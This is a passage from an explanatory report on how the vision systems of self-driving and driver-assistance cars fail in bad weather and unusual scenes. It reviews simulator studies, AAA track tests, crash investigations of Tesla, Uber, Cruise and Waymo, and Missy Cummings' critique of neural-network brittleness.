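### Simulated drives

Researchers can't tell from a miss rate measured on photographs how often a car would crash. In a simulator, the car can move, so they can see whether it detects an object in time, but the images are usually less realistic than photographs.

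Vassilev and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles an hour. They varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction across three levels each, and combined these with four degrees of obstruction of the sign. This gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios, and they later added 1,056 more extreme ones. They tested five detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, with no extra training on driving.

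Passing required the five detectors to reach an average confidence of 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its comfortable stopping distance on a dry road. The test is strict because any confidence below 0.20 counts as zero, so if one detector misses the sign, the other four must average 0.94.

In clear weather with an unobstructed view, the detectors passed easily. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign on a clear day, their average confidence was about zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only at 13.6 metres. With the ambulance still in place, it reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres both in heavy rain and in cloud, rain, fog and darkness combined. The ambulance therefore shortened the warning distance by at least 12 metres, and the bad weather shortened it by only about 2 more.

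Confidence sometimes fell as the car got closer. At night, in heavy rain and with the ambulance in place, it climbed to 0.68 at 16.6 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.6 metres, and rose past 0.75 about a metre later. A dip like this could make the planning software release the brakes when the car needs them.

In other scenarios the researchers changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour. At the stopping distance, the detectors' average confidence in the altered sign was 0.40 on a clear day and 0.02 in thick fog with a low sun. But in the fog, confidence reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres, while on the clear day it kept rising and falling until the car was about 8 metres away.

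Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail eight scenarios that they chose because detection went badly. The scenarios show how detection fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does. All eight have an obstructed or altered sign, so none isolates the effect of weather on an ordinary sign. The simulator also simplifies weather, and its cameras produce sharp images even at speeds that would blur a real picture.

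As a check, the researchers drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 miles an hour, the detectors were confident from 28 metres away, but their average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres. It recovered at 7 metres, just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 miles an hour, all five missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres, and their confidence reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. Two runs are too few to show whether speed made the difference, but they do show that several detectors can miss the same object at once, so checking one detector against another will not catch every miss.

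### Do losses add up?

Bad conditions often arrive together, as they do on a snowy night. If we know how much performance falls in darkness and how much it falls in snow, we would like to be able to work out the loss for both. Write L_A for the share of performance lost when condition A changes and L_B for the share lost when B changes. If the losses simply add up, the combined loss is

L_A + L_B.

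If each change removes a fixed share of whatever performance the other has left, the combined loss is

1 − (1 − L_A)(1 − L_B).

Losses compound if changing several conditions at once reduces performance by more than the sum of the losses from changing each one alone. Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested this in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, using VISTA, a simulator built from recordings of real drives. They varied five factors: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Their networks turned camera images directly into steering and speed. If a network left the road, the score does not show whether it failed to detect the edge or detected it and steered wrongly.

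For each condition, a network made 100 attempts to drive for 200 steps, or just under seven seconds. Most of the networks had trained only on dry summer days in the countryside with cars around. On average, moving to the city reduced performance by 31%, driving at night by 31%, replacing cars with animals by 10%, and rain by 7%.

The first formula predicts a 62% loss for the city at night, and the second predicts 52%. The measured loss was 29%, slightly less than the loss from either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights make edges easier to see at night.

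Their figures for a single network suggest that explanation is incomplete. The network used image features from BLIP-2, a model pretrained on a very large number of captioned pictures. It scored 100% in its training conditions, 92.1% in the countryside at night and 60.6% in the city by day. In the city, it scored 84.8% at night and 80.7% by day in the rain. Street lamps might explain the higher score at night, but not the one in the rain. It seems more likely that the dry daytime recordings came from harder roads. In a simulator made from recorded drives, changing the weather or the time of day may also change the road.

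Other combinations seemed to compound the harm. Performance fell by 81% when conditions changed from spring days to summer nights, and by 69% when they changed from autumn days to summer nights. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that changes of season and time of day are especially harmful together. But these figures come from networks trained in spring or autumn, which seem to have been the weaker ones, with only one or five recorded drives to learn from and no pretrained features. The 31% average for night includes the much stronger pretrained networks, so at least part of the gap between 31% and 81% may come from comparing different networks.

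Mallak and Maalouf give night and snow as an example of conditions whose effects might compound, but they discuss no result for the pair. By day, winter and snow together reduced the BLIP-2 network's performance by less than 1%. We can infer little from that about a snowy night, when headlights light up the falling flakes and there is less light to see anything else.

The type of network mattered much more than the number of changes. A vision transformer, a common modern design, scored 100% in familiar conditions when trained from scratch. It fell to 63% with one change, 56% with two and 49% with three, so most of the drop came with the first change. An older convolutional network fell to 41% with one change and hardly any further with more. The BLIP-2 network scored 89%, 88% and 90% with one, two and three changes.

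The BLIP-2 network needed about 2.4 seconds per image. A simulator can pause while the network computes, but a real car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 33 metres in that time. Features from CLIP took about 0.07 seconds and scored almost as well on average outside the training conditions (86%, compared with 89% for BLIP-2).

Performance also depended on the training conditions. Among networks trained on five drives each, the one trained in snow scored 98% after one change, while the one trained in summer scored 65%. After three changes the gap nearly disappeared, with the snow-trained network scoring 40% and the summer-trained network 36%.

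In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, increasing the training set from five summer drives to 14 also raised the average score in unfamiliar conditions, from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. They report a larger gain of 11.8 points, but that compares the 14 summer drives with five spring drives, so it includes the effect of the change in season.

Neither simulator study found a rule for calculating a combined loss from separate ones. In the stop-sign tests, the ambulance alone removed nearly all the early warning, so adding bad weather could reduce it only slightly more. Engineers therefore have to test combinations directly, such as snow at night. The number of tests grows quickly. Five weather factors give 243 combinations with three levels each and 100,000 with ten. Vassilev and colleagues call this growth a fundamental limitation of their design.

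### Production cars on a track

A car's manufacturer tunes the camera, detector, planning software and brakes to work together, so only a test of the whole car shows how well they perform together. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has twice tested whether ordinary cars brake for a pedestrian at night. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) compares new versions of four cars with the versions AAA tested in 2019. Braking at night matters because about 77% of the estimated 7,318 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2023 happened then.

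The test took place on a dry, straight track in California with no street lighting. Each car drove at 40 kilometres an hour with its headlights on low beam, while an adult-sized dummy in ordinary clothes crossed in front of it at walking pace. The driver took their foot off the accelerator when the car gave a warning but never braked. In 2019, each of the four models made four runs. None of them gave a warning or braked, and all 16 runs ended in a collision at full speed. In 2025, each made five runs, with these results:

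| Car | Avoided the dummy | Hit it at reduced speed | Hit it without reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Together, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs (60%). The Camry avoided it in five runs and the Malibu in one.

Many of the outcomes depended on a difference of a few metres in where the car began braking. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour (11.1 metres a second) needs about 6.3 metres (v²/2g) to stop if it brakes hard, at 1 g. By day, the Accord began braking more than 11 metres from the dummy and avoided it in all five runs. At night, it stopped in time in two runs, in which it began braking at 9.9 and 8.9 metres. In another night run, it began at 5.9 metres and hit the dummy at 17.5 kilometres an hour.

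Late detection doesn't explain every collision. In two runs, the Malibu began braking about 8.8 metres from the dummy. It stopped with 1.2 metres to spare in one, but in the other it barely slowed down and hit the dummy at 35 kilometres an hour. In the run that ended in a collision, the car had evidently detected something in time but didn't brake hard enough. The measurements don't show whether the software stopped detecting the dummy partway through or miscalculated how hard to brake. The runs with no reaction are also ambiguous, because a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian behaves just like one that ignores a low-confidence detection.

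The Tesla's results seem to depend partly on its driver. The car gave a warning about 25 metres from the dummy but braked automatically only at about 3 metres, too late to stop from 40 km/h. AAA's figures for distance and time to collision imply that it had slowed to about 30 km/h by then, presumably because the driver had released the accelerator, which makes an electric car brake gently. A driver who ignored the warning might have hit the dummy.

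### Reflective clothing

AAA repeated the test with the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, the kind of high-visibility clothing that American road workers and emergency crews wear. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body linked to American insurers, had already found that some braking systems were less likely to recognise pedestrians in high-visibility clothing, but it had not tested this outfit.

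By day, high-visibility clothing on the dummy did no harm and sometimes helped. At night, it helped some cars avoid the dummy, but the Accord stopped detecting the dummy altogether. The Accord reacted in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothes. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, the Accord gave no warning, did not brake, and hit the dummy at full speed in all five runs. The Camry avoided the dummy in all five runs with each outfit.

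Reflective clothing made this car less likely to stop for a road worker, even though it makes the worker more visible to human drivers. The most plausible explanation is that the reflective strips send the headlamps' light straight back to the camera and appear as bright bars, which may saturate the pixels and break up the outline of the body. A detector trained on few such pictures might not recognise the bars as part of a person. The test measured only what the cars did, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

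Four saloon cars do not represent the market, and five runs are too few to judge even one of them reliably. A car that avoids the dummy only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five runs. The cars were also in good condition. Dealers had calibrated the sensors on three of them before the test, and the Tesla did not need calibration. AAA tested at only one speed, on a dry road. At 60 kilometres an hour, stopping with the same hard braking would take about 14 metres. If darkness prevented the Accord from detecting the dummy more than about 10 metres away, the car would have hit the dummy at that speed even in its best runs.

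## Which crashes and vehicle recalls trace back to vision failing in changed conditions?

Among the best-known failures on American roads, only a series of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust appear to have happened mainly because the cameras could not see well enough. In most of the others, the sensors detected the person, bus or flooded road, but a later step went wrong.

AAA's testers could observe only what a car did. After a real crash, investigators can often read the car's logs, which record what the software detected and when, and look for the first step that failed. The failure may be in sensing, if the sensors recorded too little, or in recognition, if the detector missed or mislabelled what they recorded. It may also be in tracking, prediction (estimating where each object will go), planning or human supervision. Several of these steps can fail in one crash.

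| Case | Unusual condition | What failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, nine crashes | Glare, fog, dust | Sensing or recognition, then the warning to the driver | Open federal investigation |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Person pushing a bicycle across a dark road | Recognition, tracking, prediction, planning and supervision | Completed federal investigation |
| Cruise, June 2022 | Oncoming car during a left turn | Prediction, then planning | Expert's account |
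| Cruise, March 2023 | Articulated bus | Prediction | Company's account, in two versions |
| Waymo, construction zones | Closed ramps and lanes | Unknown | News reports |
| Waymo, floods | Standing water on fast roads | Planning | Recall report |
| Waymo, school buses | Bus stopped with lights flashing | Mostly planning | Recall report and open investigations |

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes, using only cameras to perceive the road. Earlier Teslas also used radar, which works well in fog, but Tesla began to abandon it in mid-2021. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said at the time that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that it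 added more error than information.

During the same change, Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system", a run-time monitor, meaning software that checks during operation whether the perception system is still reliable. If glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras, the monitor should warn the driver early enough to take over. A camera-only car depends heavily on this warning because it has no other type of sensor to fall back on.

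On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) hit and killed a pedestrian. Green Car Reports' *The NHTSA is looking at the safety of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y and places the crash in Rimrock, Arizona. Bloomberg published footage from the car in 2025 that shows glare from a low sun. Tesla submitted its crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day.

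In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars based on reports of four crashes, one of them fatal. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the other three crashes involved Model 3 cars, and one report alleged an injury.

NHTSA closed that first stage on 18 March 2026. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers to the investigators revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the monitor missed the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

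These findings describe two separate software failures. FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, and the monitor did not detect in time that the cameras had become unreliable. NHTSA's summary doesn't show whether FSD lost the vehicle because the cameras recorded too little information or because the network processed the images incorrectly. Strong glare can saturate the pixels, so in glare the cameras are the more likely cause. In moderate fog, the vehicle may still be visible in the image, so the network could be at fault.

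A faster car needs an earlier alert. At 100 kilometres an hour on a dry road, the stopping formula given earlier yields about 81 metres if the driver reacts within one second and brakes hard. The car would cover that distance in 2.9 seconds at its original speed, so an alert any later leaves too little room to stop. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up and understand the scene needs the alert about 4.4 seconds ahead, and gentler braking would require an even earlier one. If fog prevents the cameras from detecting obstacles more than 50 metres away, an alert triggered by an obstacle comes too late in both cases, so the monitor has to issue the alert when it detects the fog.

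### Tesla's update and the upgraded investigation

On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's opening summary for this stage (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and adds six recent incidents that may be related. The 3.2 million are all the cars with FSD in the models under investigation, not cars in which NHTSA has found a fault.

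Tesla concluded from its analysis that its update to the monitor "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. AP (2026) reported that, according to Tesla, the update would have prevented those three crashes. That is a stronger claim than the one in NHTSA's documents, because an update could affect a crash just by triggering the alert earlier or lowering the speed of impact. Even if AP's version is right, the other six crashes would still have happened. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

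On a call with investors in April 2025, Tesla described a second remedy, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the camera's loss of performance in glare. If this means that the network reads raw sensor values instead of a processed picture, it could preserve detail that processing would discard, but it could not recover detail from pixels that had already reached their capacity. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, the test results, and a list of the cars and software versions that use it.

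That request is one of 24 in NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the monitor takes to recognise a problem and alert the driver. It also asks how many training images showed fog, glare or airborne dust for two versions of the monitoring software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. A monitor that learns from examples can suffer from distribution shift too. If few of its training images showed airborne dust, it may fail to recognise dust for the same reason that the detector fails to see through it.

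In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and what it gave up to do so. Raising the threshold for reporting an object would reduce false alarms but cause more misses, so fixing phantom braking this way could make FSD slower to react to a real car in fog. NHTSA has not said that this happened.

NHTSA also asks for the tests and internal discussions behind "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already submitted. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. Its title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the letter does not describe the document's contents.

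Tesla had until 12 August to answer. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the nine crashes, the radar document, the alerts and the changes to reduce false braking. News coverage up to December 2026 mentions neither a recall nor an end to the investigation, so it appears to still be open. NHTSA has raised concerns about a defect but has not concluded that there is one.

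### What the drivers knew

A driver watching the road can sometimes brake in time even if the cameras fail. NHTSA notes in its letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver watching the road could have missed the new alert more easily. NHTSA asks Tesla why it made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers.

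A footnote on Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether public statements like these are accurate, given the footnote. A driver who believed them would have less reason to take over when fog set in.

Poor supervision is hard to separate from poor vision when the driver is the main witness. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the closure. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was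 on, and no published evidence shows whether the cameras detected the closure. If the driver's account is true, he failed to supervise the car, and its perception or planning also failed.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019. The report is the most complete public account of such a failure because it includes how the software interpreted its surroundings at each moment.

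The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 110 metres away. A car at that speed that starts braking hard after one second stops in about 47 metres on a dry road. With comfortable braking, at about 3 metres per second squared, it stops in about 84 metres after the same delay. The sensors therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop, even in the dark.

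The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and kept switching between the two from 3.9 to 2.7 seconds before impact. It changed the label to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, to "unknown" at 1.5 seconds, and back to "bicycle" at 1.2 seconds. It never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the designers had not accounted for people who cross the road away from a crossing.

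These changes of label mattered more because, after each one, Uber's software ignored the woman's earlier positions when it predicted her path. It could not calculate her speed from a single position, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still. At other moments it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

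The car still did not brake immediately, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. Uber relied on the human driver to act during that second, in which the car covered about 19 metres. It had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. The car was doing 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

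The driver had been looking down at a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers, and cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lack of oversight as contributing factors.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Although Uber ran this simulation itself, after engineers knew what had gone wrong, the result supports the view that the sensors had recorded enough to identify her in time. The original software had no way to handle a person with a bicycle in an unexpected place, and it lost the record of her earlier movement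 whenever it changed her label.

### Two Cruise collisions

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had two collisions in San Francisco in which its software wrongly predicted how other vehicles would move. Cummings describes both in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

In June 2022, a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car, which was going too fast to make that turn, continued straight and hit the Cruise, injuring people in both cars. The Cruise had evidently detected the other car, since it stopped in response.

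In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible middle. The collision surprised experts because the car carried lidar, radar and cameras, and a bus is easy to detect. According to Cummings, Cruise attributed the crash to a faulty model that estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and discarded the lidar's correct measurement.

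Suppose an ordinary bus is 12 metres long and an articulated one is 18. If a model detects the front of an articulated bus but assumes the shorter length, it will place the rear 6 metres too far forward, and lidar readings from the real rear will seem to come from empty road. Software that combines sensor data has to discard some measurements because spray, dust and reflections produce false ones. It commonly discards those that disagree most with its current estimate, so when that estimate is wrong, it discards the measurements that would correct it.

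Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, gave a different explanation in April 2023. He wrote that the car had recognised the bus as one that could bend and had detected both sections. As the bus pulled out, its rear section hid the front one. The car then predicted the bus's movement from the hidden front section and gave too little weight to the rear section, which it could see slowing down. Cruise updated the software through a recall of 300 cars.

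In both versions, a prediction overrode a correct measurement, but they differ on whether the bus was unfamiliar. If the model treated it as an ordinary bus, the system failed on something rare in its training data. In Vogt's version, the software could recognize an articulated bus but predicted its movement badly when part of it disappeared from view. Adding pictures of articulated buses to the training set would help if the bus was unfamiliar, but wouldn't necessarily fix the prediction error Vogt described.

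### Waymo at closed roads and floods

In a United States vehicle recall, the manufacturer declares a safety defect and offers a remedy, often without requiring a visit to a garage. For driverless taxis, the remedy is usually a software update. The number of recalled cars includes every car that ran the defective software, whether or not it malfunctioned.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (Head Topics, 2026), an article on a news aggregator, reports at least 13 entries into closed zones in five weeks. According to the article, the first was in Phoenix in early April, when a car drove past a ramp closure sign, and others followed in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, after Waymo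 had restricted its driving on freeways.

Construction zones are a typical case of distribution shift, because the cones and signs are arranged differently each time and do not match the stored map. The detector may have missed the cones, the software may have detected every cone but failed to infer that a row of them closes the road, or the planning software may have kept to its route despite a recognised closure. The published reports do not distinguish between these possibilities, and they do not cite poor visibility as a cause.

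The evidence is clearer for a May 2026 recall over flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, a car on a higher-speed road might detect a flooded lane that could be impassable and slow down but not stop. The car detected the water, so the failure was mainly in planning. Perception may still have contributed, because the water's surface hides the road and makes the depth hard to judge. As a temporary measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected cars had these changes by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026). The permanent remedy was still in development.

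An accident in Santa Monica in January 2026 also gives little sign of a vision failure. A Waymo car travelling at about 17 miles an hour near a primary school struck a nine-year-old girl who had just climbed out of a car in a line of traffic, causing minor injuries. Cameras cannot detect a child before she comes into view. Head Topics reports that NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

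### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a media report that one of its cars had failed to stay stopped for a school bus. The Austin school district then told the agency that it had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. According to The Robot Report, one car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

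Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which gives Waymo's account, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then drove on before it had turned off its lights or folded away its stop sign. The cars had presumably detected the bus, since they responded to it, so the failure was most likely in planning, specifically in the rule for when to move again. Investigators could still find a recognition failure in the logs, for example if the software stopped detecting the flashing lights while the car was waiting.

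Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo said a software fault had contributed to the violations and that it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. But NHTSA (2026) found that most of the incidents in its investigation had occurred after that date. In early November 2026 it opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall's remedy works.

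Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but a citation depends on someone recording and pursuing the violation, and American schools are closed for much of the summer. The claim would be easier to judge if we knew how often Waymo cars met a stopped school bus over the same period.

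At least one incident may have been caused by human error. Head Topics reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January and similar ones but has not yet determined a cause.

### Why these reports cannot give a failure rate by weather

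It is tempting to count the Tesla crashes in fog and glare and conclude that FSD is a certain amount more dangerous in those conditions. The crash rate in fog is

(crashes in fog with the system engaged) / (miles in fog with the system engaged),

and the public record does not provide either number reliably.

NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather. Without mileage by weather, crash counts can't show whether FSD crashes more often per mile in poor visibility. Suppose nine of 100 FSD crashes happened in poor visibility. If 3% of FSD's miles were in poor visibility, the crash rate there would be about 3.2 times the rate in good visibility. If the share were 9%, the rates would be equal, and if it were 18%, the rate in poor visibility would be less than half the rate in good visibility.

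The count of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office complained more generally of dangerous gaps in the agency's data on automated vehicles. Glare is especially easy to overlook because it occurs under clear skies and can last only a few seconds, so a crash report may correctly record the weather as clear.

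NHTSA's definitions also affect the count. Its letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, which excludes ordinary rain and darkness because wipers and headlights can deal with them. We can therefore learn little about rainy nights from the nine crashes. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. This includes crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment, but it can also include some in which the driver took over in good time and then made a mistake.

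Even complete counts would reflect both the car's performance and the driver's. A driver who distrusts FSD in fog may switch it off, which removes both the miles and the possible crash from the record. If a driver keeps it on and brakes in time when the perception system fails, no crash is recorded. If drivers became less attentive, crashes in fog could rise without any change in the cameras or software. To measure how often the perception system fails, a company would have to record visibility on every mile and count missed objects and late alerts even when no crash followed.

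## What does Missy Cummings argue, and how well does it stand up?

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, is a professor at George Mason University in Virginia, where she directs the autonomy and robotics centre. According to her World Economic Forum biography, *Mary Cummings*, she was also senior safety adviser to NHTSA.

Her warnings about surprising failures and inattentive supervisors have held up. Her description of how neural networks see is partly wrong, and her strongest claim, that no neural network can ever reason under uncertainty, goes beyond the evidence. In her 2023 essay in IEEE Spectrum, she asks for more government oversight of self-driving cars and limits on where they may operate, but she doesn't want them banned.

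### The argument of 2021

The 2021 article that contains her definition of brittleness also makes her case most fully. Cummings argues in four steps:

1. Machine-learned vision works from the bottom up. It builds its description of a scene from patterns in the sensor data.
2. People also reason from the top down, using context and experience to fill in what they cannot see. Uncertain scenes require both kinds of reasoning.
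3. More training data fills gaps one at a time, at high cost, and every new sensor or condition opens another gap.
4. Systems that rely on machine learning should therefore not operate in safety-critical settings without significant human oversight.

The last step also assumes that a human supervisor can notice a problem and supply the missing reasoning in time.

Cummings illustrates top-down reasoning with the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three V shapes and three discs that each have a wedge missing. Most people see two overlapping triangles, although neither is fully drawn. In her view, a vision algorithm would find only the Vs and the discs.

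She then ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve, extending a scheme that Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Keeping a car between clear lane lines takes skill, which becomes automatic after some practice. Responding to a visible stop sign means following the rule to slow down and stop before it. If leaves cover part of the sign, the driver needs knowledge to work out what it is before applying the rule. A scene such as a junction with several contradictory signs requires expertise, because no rule fits and the driver has to use judgment.

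Weather can move a task up this scale. Lane keeping is a skill on a clear road, but when snow covers part of the markings, the driver has to infer where the rest of the line runs. Cummings accepts that computers perform well at the skill level as long as the sensors work, and that most driving may be at the lower levels. Her later slides, *AI Deployment Lessons Learned*, keep the four levels and add an "Uncertainty Wall".

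Some engineers hope to fix brittleness by combining neural networks with hand-written rules. Cummings argues that this combination would cover skills and rules but still could not handle a scene that no rule fits.

In the article, she says such reasoning is beyond machine learning "at least for the foreseeable future". In an October 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, she went further and said that no neural network, however deep, could ever reason under uncertainty.

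### Do neural networks see only edges?

Cummings traces brittleness to edge detection. She says the algorithm finds where dark meets light, turns those edges into line segments, and learns which arrangements of lines go with a label such as "tiger". When snow covers part of a lane marking, the edges no longer match what the system has learned.

The simplest edge filter subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour. In the earlier example of a coat (40) in front of a wall (120), the result would be 80 in clear air and 18 in fog, where the camera recorded 164 and 182. If the next step ignored everything below 30, no later step would receive the outline of the coat. To this extent, her account explains how a small change in an image can have a large effect.

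But a neural network learns its own filters during training rather than using a fixed edge detector. Filters in the first layer often respond to edges or patches of colour, and later layers combine their outputs into textures and parts of objects. The network never has to make a list of line segments. If networks saw only outlines, ResNet-50 should have chosen shape over texture in the test by Geirhos and colleagues, but it did so only 22% of the time. Burgert and colleagues later found that such networks depend mainly on small parts and local edges, which is closer to what Cummings describes.

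Her account fits some lane-tracking software better than it fits object detectors. A report on her own road tests, Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022), in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, notes that many lane trackers do look for line segments. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.)

She also overstates how exact a match a network needs. She told the Carnegie Council that a network cannot recognise anything that fails to match its learned weights, and that it has no ability to see "close approximations". But a detector gives a graded score, so it can register a close approximation. YOLO11x gave the pedestrian dummy in Ingolstadt a confidence of 0.51 in a cloudburst. A network can also learn what a tiger is without the tens of thousands of similar pictures that the 2021 article claims it needs. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures for each of its 1,000 categories, one of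 which is the tiger.

These errors weaken her explanation more than her conclusion, because a network that relies on texture can also miss a pedestrian when rain blurs the image.

### Do they use context?

Cummings defines top-down reasoning as perception driven by expectations. Neural networks already do some top-down reasoning by that definition. Li and colleagues found that vision-language models often relied on the setting to determine whether an object was present, and made mistakes when the object didn't suit the scene. Models with no top-down influence would not make those mistakes.

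The Cruise collision with an articulated bus, which she cites herself, poses the same problem for her argument. In both accounts of the crash, the software had an expectation and gave it more weight than a correct measurement. She could answer that a human driver would have dropped the expectation on seeing the back of the bus, and that this ability to judge one's own assumptions is what she means by reasoning. That definition is more demanding than the one in her article, and it better describes what the software lacks.

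The evidence on her example of a hidden stop sign is mixed. When a parked ambulance covered part of the sign, the five detectors tested by Vassilev and colleagues had almost no confidence in it at the stopping distance, as she would predict. But those detectors processed each image separately. Driverless taxis also carry detailed maps, which can record a stop sign that is now hidden by leaves. The map supplies the expectation that she says is missing, although roadworks can make the map wrong.

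Models that combine vision and language could in principle draw on much broader knowledge. Waymo and the British company Wayve have published research models of this kind for driving. General-purpose vision-language models give some idea of how well such models use context. On Yan and colleagues' questions about bad weather, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually chose the right fallback action but often failed to identify the main danger. These models clearly use context, but not reliably enough to drive a car.

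Cummings would probably object to putting such models in cars at all. In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, her slides for a systems-engineering audience, she writes of generative AI, "Never in safety-critical systems". In a September 2026 *Q&A* in Physics Today, she explained that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and said that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design".

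This is true of chatbots as people normally use them, because the software picks words partly at random, but it isn't true of neural networks in general. A trained detector gives practically the same answer each time it receives exactly the same image, and engineers can largely remove the randomness from a language model too. A car can still behave differently on two similar drives, because its cameras never record exactly the same image again and a small difference can push an object's score below the detection threshold.

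### Does more data fill only one gap at a time?

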